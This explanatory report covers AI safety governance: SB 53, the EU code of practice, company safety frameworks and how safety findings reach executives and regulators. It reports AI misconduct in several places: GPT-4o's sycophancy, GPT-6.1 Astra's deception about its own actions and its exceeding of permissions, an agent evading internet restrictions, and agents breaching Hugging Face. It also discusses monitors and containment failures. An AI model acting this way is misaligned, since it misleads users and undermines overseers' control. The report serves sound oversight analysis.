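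SB 53 also leaves scientific questions open. It counts a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk, but it has no test for such assistance. Each company decides how to assess the risk and then publishes its method. A result like the one from the trial of novices in a biology laboratory would not settle whether a model gives expert-level assistance, and researchers who want the phrase to have a definite meaning will have to propose a measure for it.

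### The EU code of practice

The European Union passed its law first and then asked experts to fill in the details. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves it to a code of practice to specify which risks to test for and how. It instructs the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to arrange that code.

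The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Anderljung, who had led the 2023 proposal, and Bommasani and Anka Reuel, who both worked on the California report. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on each of the three drafts, which appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. Model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

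| The Act's general duty | What the code adds |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | A standard form that lists what to record |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Four risks that every such developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must set the level of risk they will accept in advance |
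| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods | Outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Protect the model adequately against theft | A stated security goal that covers at least outside criminals and insiders |

The code therefore keeps a version of the outside checking that California dropped. But it is voluntary, and a developer may use other means to show that it complies with the Act. Signing makes this simpler, because the Commission has accepted the code as adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

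The chairs were independent, but they needed companies to sign. The code would have been of little use to the Commission if no major developer had accepted it, so companies had influence over the text even without a vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, complained that the separate workshops gave model developers privileged access. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft made the assessment of some risks, including risks to fundamental rights, largely optional. The final code requires developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but risks to those rights are not among the four that developers must always assess.

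The three drafts are public, but the comments on them are not in an open file like an American docket, so it is hard to tell how far companies changed the text. If the AI Office published the comments with the commenters' affiliations, researchers could repeat the analysis by Tran and colleagues and also compare each request with the wording of the next draft to see whether it was adopted.

The code is also partly temporary. Under the Act, developers can rely on it until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, a technical document that gives companies that follow it a presumption of compliance. Volunteer committees draft these standards over several years, and companies can pay staff to attend. A researcher who wants her measure to outlast the code would have to join a committee through her national standards body and find funding for her time.

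## Getting a safety finding acted on inside an AI company

California's SB 53 and the European code of practice both call for the largest AI developers to write their own frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody yet knows what legally counts as a breach. An employee who finds that a model is dangerous therefore has to follow a procedure the company designed and persuade an executive who may want to launch the model.

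### From an evaluator's proposal to company policy

The frameworks began in 2023, when METR, an evaluator then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers state in advance which capabilities their safeguards could not handle, and promise to stop there until the safeguards improved. It called such a statement a responsible scaling policy. Anthropic consulted ARC Evals and published the first one in September 2023. Anthropic's policy graded models by safety levels, based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories, and committed the company to pause if its models outpaced the safeguards for their level.

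The idea spread quickly. That autumn, as Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* put "responsible capability scaling", including readiness to pause, first on a list of nine practices. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul that month to publish frameworks of their own. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the first three company policies all set conditions for halting development and deployment. The proposal probably succeeded partly because companies could adopt it without delaying any current product, and the summits gave them a date by which to have something to show.

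The promise to stop became harder to keep as models approached the thresholds. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on published safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to commit alone while competitors raced ahead.

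Kaplan has a point, since a pause by one careful company may only give the lead to a less careful one. But a company will seldom have a significant lead when several rivals release comparable models within weeks of each other, so the new condition will rarely require a pause. OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure their risk against each other's, standards could fall across the industry without any company deciding to lower them.

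OpenAI has since proposed a rule meant to keep careful companies from losing out to careless ones. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want all developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They suggest basing the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and, like compute thresholds, do not capture what a model gains by reasoning step by step. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

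### Who tests, who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Company teams, sometimes with outside testers, measure whether a model has reached a level called High or a more dangerous one called Critical. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and may recommend release, more tests or stronger protection. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The forum post *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out at the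 time that the framework did not name the advisory group's members.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 (OpenAI is rewriting it) | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 |
| Who tests | Company teams and some outside testers | Company teams and some outside testers | Company teams and some outside testers |
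| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety teams, through reports to senior management | Safety teams, through a safety case |
| Who has the final say | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| Who can overrule | The board, advised by its safety committee | The board; a separate trust can choose most of its members | The framework names nobody |

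Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive whose job includes checking that the company follows its policy. Version 2 of the policy required both the officer and the chief executive to approve a decision. Version 3.0 changed the company's commitments more than it changed who decides. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the evidence, but its framework does not specify which council decides in which case.

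Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most frameworks did not make clear who made the final decision or who held a veto. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and 7 of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The study assessed written commitments rather than behaviour, and it was done before Anthropic dropped its pledge. If a company's framework is vague, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is careful in practice.

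On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two reasons for the rewrite. A new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. It then made continuous monitoring compulsory when training its strongest models, which requires about 20 percent more computing.

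By 9 November, OpenAI had not published a replacement for the framework on its *Safety* page. Nine days later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. The advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, with oversight by the board's committee. This description is looser than the one in the 2025 framework, but it comes from a summary, and the new framework may be firmer. The summary leaves unclear whether the head of safety can block a release or only advise against it.

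OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet California and EU laws. In September the Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the claim in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. No authority has ruled on it. If one upholds the claim, staff who want such an assessment done will be able to point to the law as well as to company policy.

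OpenAI's August pause is the clearest sign that a rule written in advance can work. The company's 2025 framework required safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI paused work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Hugging Face break-in shows the weakness of this approach, since a rule that depends on a model's measured capability cannot protect anyone if the company underestimates that capability.

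Many findings fall outside these frameworks. None of the three has a threshold for dangerous medical advice, so if the researcher who compared a chatbot's answers in English and Portuguese worked for its developer, she would have to rely on the ordinary launch process, in which product managers, lawyers and safety staff weigh many things at once. A fault that OpenAI missed in 2025 also fell outside the frameworks.

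### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong, and is unusually frank for a company's account of its own mistake.

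The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one and compare their reactions, users seemed to like the new version. Expert testers who talked to the model at length did not report sycophancy, but some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although flattering users was already against its published principles for model behaviour.

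Managers therefore had to weigh a vague impression against numbers that favoured release. They chose to release the update, a decision the company later called wrong. Users complained almost at once. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of the behaviour, and the next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked because OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the update and to judge it. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so the fault raised the score that was supposed to detect faults. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on whether users were pleased, but the testers had no numbers to support them, and the Challenger engineers had lost their argument for a similar reason.

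OpenAI promised afterwards that senior staff would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and that concerns about deception, reliability or personality could block a launch even if no measurement supported them and the A/B tests looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had seen it. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. It confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision.

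Here the finding was a set of test results that staff could compare with those of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. She said it also exceeded its authority more often, carrying on without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

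OpenAI had several reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, notes that the company was about to open its developer conference, where it had launched products before. Anthropic had also just released a strong competitor, Claude Opus 5.5. The new model was less "lazy", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that a more persistent model is more useful but also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask.

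Other things made the decision easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models a few days earlier over a separate incident, and governments and journalists were watching it closely. It could keep the underlying model and train it further, so it lost time but not the whole investment. Altman told a television interviewer that the decision was a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Programmers have reason to complain if an assistant lies about which files it has changed, so the safety and product teams had similar reasons to wait.

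| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the finding | Some testers' impression that the model felt off | Worse results than the previous model on deception and staying within permission |
| What stood against it | Good standard tests and users who liked the model | A planned launch, a developer conference, a rival's new model and gains in persistence |
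| Rule fixed in advance | None for sycophancy | An internal "bar" that OpenAI has not published |
| Decision | Release, then withdrawal from the third day | No release; further training of the same underlying model |

It is not clear whether the bar was a number OpenAI had fixed before the tests or a judgement senior staff made afterwards. Deception and exceeding permission are not among the three capabilities in the 2025 framework, so it did not require OpenAI to hold the model back. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to find out how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Both commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

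Baronchelli also compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail. US carmakers certify their own cars, but the government writes the standards and can order a recall. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. But no US agency has a standard for how often an AI agent may exceed its permission, so someone would have to write one first.

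Two cases cannot show that companies act on numbers but not on impressions. OpenAI had more safety procedures in 2026 than in 2025, and it had just been through a serious accident. Outsiders also learn only about findings that led to a visible decision. If staff raised a similar concern about another model and managers released it without incident, nobody outside the company would know.

### Fixing the rule before the result

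Established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe this order in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and find that safety practices for the most advanced AI often depart from established methods. The order matters because people who have seen the results and know the launch date can find a reason to accept them.

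A written rule also needs to assign the burden of proof. Suppose a company gives its old and new models 1,000 tasks each, and the old model exceeds its permissions in 20 tasks and the new one in 30. The rate has risen from 2 to 3 percent, but the standard error of the difference is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so chance could explain the rise.

If the rule blocks a release only when the new model is significantly worse, the company releases the model. If the rule allows a release only when the tests rule out a rise of more than one point, the company holds the model back, because these results are compatible with a rise of about 2.1 points. The data are the same, and the decisions differ only because the rules put the burden of proof on different sides. At the Challenger teleconference that burden shifted without anyone announcing it, and a written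 rule makes such a shift harder.

The stricter rule requires more testing. If both models exceed their permissions 2 percent of the time, the company needs about 2,400 tasks per model to have an 80 percent chance of proving that the new one is no worse. A safety team that proposes such a rule should ask for the testing budget at the same time, or managers will drop the rule the first time it delays a harmless model.

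Someone also needs the authority to act on the result. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got round the company's internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's later guidelines recommend an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses the run.

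### Safety cases

A company cannot write a numerical rule for every danger, especially for models whose abilities nobody has seen before. A safety case is more flexible. It is a structured argument that breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that the person deciding can see which is weakest. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

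For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will do no harm outside the company's systems. That could depend on three smaller claims: the model has no route to the internet, a monitor will notice if it finds one, and staff will stop the run before any damage occurs. The company could support these by having other models try to escape, planting fake escapes for the monitor to catch, and timing staff responses. In the incident of 20 September, the first claim was false, the second was true and the third was doubtful. An executive reading such a case beforehand might well have asked how long it takes to stop a run.

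The number of layers can also mislead the reader. If each of the three protections fails once in 20 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000. But a model clever enough to find a gap in the network may also be clever enough to avoid the monitor, so the failures may not be independent. The case therefore needs evidence that each protection works and that they do not share a weakness.

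On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed the Astra decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include checking training data by hand, setting limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

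The operational guidelines deal more directly with how a finding reaches the people who decide. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run. Before they did, staff would write down their dissents as a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that the project has failed and explain why. A vague concern like that of the GPT-4o testers would then be on file before the decision, and the people approving the run would have to read it. Staff would also not have to object aloud in a meeting.

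In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's proposal a great improvement, but he doubts it would be enough for very advanced systems. He worries that a list of known dangers encourages people to overlook dangers that are not on it. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff to those who can block a run, because the three approvers all come from the same level of management. He also wants the company to record an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if the safeguards stop it.

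The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads OpenAI as assuming that the training must happen and trying to keep accidents to a minimum. He objects to that assumption and thinks a company should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with other people's systems before it trains at all. Neighbours of a chemical plant would want the same kind of guarantee, but nobody can guarantee zero accidents, and requiring it would stop the training altogether. Mowshowitz would accept some risk if the possible damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it.

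OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its public release. A safety case written under them would not have covered the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

Other industries have learned that a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The people who write a safety case for an AI model usually want the model to succeed, so some of the work has to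 go to people with a reason to find faults. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Executives should also be suspicious of a safety case that lists no unresolved weaknesses.

### The people whose job is to raise concerns

Procedures work only if staff use them. Researchers have interviewed staff at technology companies about what happens when they do. Most of these studies concern ethics and fairness rather than catastrophic risk, but the people interviewed deal with similar managers and launch deadlines.

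*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development, and identified three obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, so ethics staff struggled to get attention for anything that might delay one. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, which are hard to define for ethical problems. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that staff relied on. As a result, individuals took on personal risk when they raised an issue, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

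Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many said their companies acted on a problem only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and that performance reviews gave no credit for preventing harm. Incentives explain this more than bad character does. An engineer who prevents an accident has nothing to show her manager that compares to the user numbers for a new feature.

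Whether a concern is acted on also depends on how much power the person raising it has. David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people for *It's about Power*. Some of the engineers' concerns were small enough for them to fix themselves. Others were about whether the product should exist at all, and most engineers could do little about those except refuse the work or leave, which is easier for people with savings and secure immigration status.

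These studies rely on volunteers describing their own experiences, so they probably overrepresent people who are frustrated with their employers. They cannot show how often a company acts on a concern. But people in different companies describe the same obstacles, and the GPT-4o decision closely fits the account of Ali and colleagues, since OpenAI had to weigh a launch against a concern that had no metric.

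Accounts from frontier AI companies are fewer and more personal. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 after three and a half years. His is one person's account, but few people have seen as many launches from the inside. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, reported in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wrote that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wants AI companies to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, where back-up systems catch human mistakes. He believes new rules alone will not be enough because the main problem is culture. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

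Staff can also lose money by speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow and does little for an ordinary engineer who notices a problem.

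Written procedures can make it less risky for an individual to raise a safety concern. Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for fairness in AI. The participants saw such checklists as a way to make the efforts of individual advocates a normal part of the work. Asking why a required test is missing takes less courage than asking managers to delay a launch over a new worry. Once a test is on the launch list, organisational inertia favours safety, because someone has to argue for removing it.

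The employee with the Portuguese results would therefore do better to start well before a launch. Once her questions are on the list of release tests, she and the team that owns the list could agree on the failure rate that would block a release, and she could get a named person to sign the result. If the next model fails, she can report that it missed a standard her colleagues had already accepted. If managers release it anyway, there will be a record of who decided and what they knew.

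## Passing what companies know to governments

A company owns the record of who approved a model's release and what they knew. A regulator sees that record only if the company shares it, an employee discloses it, or a law requires the company to hand it over.

### Why the evidence starts inside companies

Companies run their strongest models for weeks or months before anyone else can. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the July breach was a research model that existed only inside the company, so no academic could have bought access to it.

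Companies also own the logs. After the breach, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar behaviour, using around 7,000 dedicated chips and spending more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Few regulators could afford that search, even if OpenAI gave them the data.

Other evidence comes from watching a company's own staff at work. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind this argument, including Anthropic's in-house tests of AI research, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how its models were used internally. Outsiders cannot repeat the survey, though they can question Anthropic's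 reasoning.

| Channel | Who chooses what to share | How fast | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The company, above a legal minimum in some places | On release day | Read it and ask questions |
| Government testing institute | The company, under a voluntary agreement | Usually before release | Report faults to the company and warn ministers |
| Independent or embedded evaluator | The company sets the access, and the evaluator writes the report | Weeks to months | Publish, within the agreement, and testify |
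| Legal report | The law, though the company first judges whether an incident counts | One to 15 days after the company knows | Investigate and seek fines |
| Member of staff | The employee | At any time | Learn which documents to demand |

### System cards and government testers

Officials see a system card at the same time as everyone else, so they cannot use it to influence the release. A model that the company never releases may have no card. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", and the company judges what is relevant.

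A company can also answer a question in its card without giving much information. OpenAI wrote that the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models included public internet material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, gave this description a zero for explaining how the company acquires data. A regulator could not tell from it whether the data included medical records.

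Government testers can learn more, and earlier. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Information moves quickly when the company that receives a finding wants to fix the fault. When a fix would delay a launch, the institutes can only advise and tell ministers.

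In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The system would probably not have caught either of the two incidents below, since both happened while OpenAI was running models internally.

### Evaluators outside and inside the company

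METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens to run their models. It still depends on the companies, because any of them can refuse the next request. Even so, after reviewing Anthropic's February report using unpublished material, METR publicly concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

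That review came out on 8 May, more than two months after the report. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November, by which time Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and METR published its findings 64 days after the assessment period ended. METR also said that, except where noted, nobody had removed information that mattered to its conclusions. Without that statement, an official could not tell whether the report was reassuring only because a company had cut the bad parts.

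Companies have some reason to be careful about access. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

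Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

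Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports and can ask for cuts only in defined categories, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can tell readers what kind of material it cut and whether it agreed with the cuts. SecureBio, a biosafety group with narrower access, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

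Anthropic compared this to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But bank inspectors work for the state, the bank does not choose them, and they can use legal powers if it ignores them, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

OpenAI's version took 65 days and is narrower. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a smaller job than it had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

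Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce cannot share results about models that exist only inside the company, according to Mowshowitz, although such a model drove the Hugging Face breach.

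Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, includes OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and discloses that Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI. The terms themselves support much of the criticism.

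Even with more access, tests would have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than the one tested. Logs of what a model did in real use are therefore often more useful to a government than another test score, but companies share them least.

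### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

A legal duty to report leaves companies less choice about what they tell governments. Under the EU's code of practice, a signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident has two days to send the AI Office a first report if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The AI Office can then demand documents and impose fines.

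California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which is unusual because most rules apply only once a model is released. The public sees only anonymised annual summaries, so other companies may not learn enough to recognise the same fault in their own systems. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports.

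How the laws define a reportable incident matters as much as the deadlines. Most of California's categories require a death or injury. If a model breaks into another company's systems and injures nobody, the incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke that, and in doing so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether this happened. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in Portuguese, the European reporting duty would apply only if the advice caused serious harm, and California's would probably never apply.

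### Staff who speak out

An employee can tell an official something the same day, without waiting for a committee or a lawyer to approve it, but she also takes the largest personal risk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed his account.

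Outsiders cannot check either version, but the dispute affects other staff whichever is true, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. SB 53 protects covered staff who take concerns to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include private evaluators, even those the company has invited in.

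A tip to an official is rarely conclusive. It mainly shows which documents to request, so it is far more useful to an authority that can compel a company to produce them than to one that can only ask.

### The Hugging Face breach

These dates follow the flow of information and leave out how the agents got in.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Days since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
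| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, before anyone has linked it to OpenAI | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | 4 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research publish 91 pages | 37 |
| 30 September | METR's president gives written testimony to the US Senate | 35 |
| Mid-November | California sues OpenAI | about 47 |

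Three days passed before disclosure, which is quick for a corporate breach, but the delay left other users of the platform at risk because they did not yet know to check their accounts. During the next four days, Hugging Face was dealing with an unknown attacker, and OpenAI did not know how far its agents had got. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that after an internal investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that it had already done so. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have connected the attack to OpenAI sooner.

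The 37 days between attribution and the full reports did less harm than they might have, because partial accounts came out in between. Hugging Face's technical report was available by 29 July, when Fortune (2026) described it, and OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. During those weeks, however, officials had to rely on what the two companies chose to tell them.

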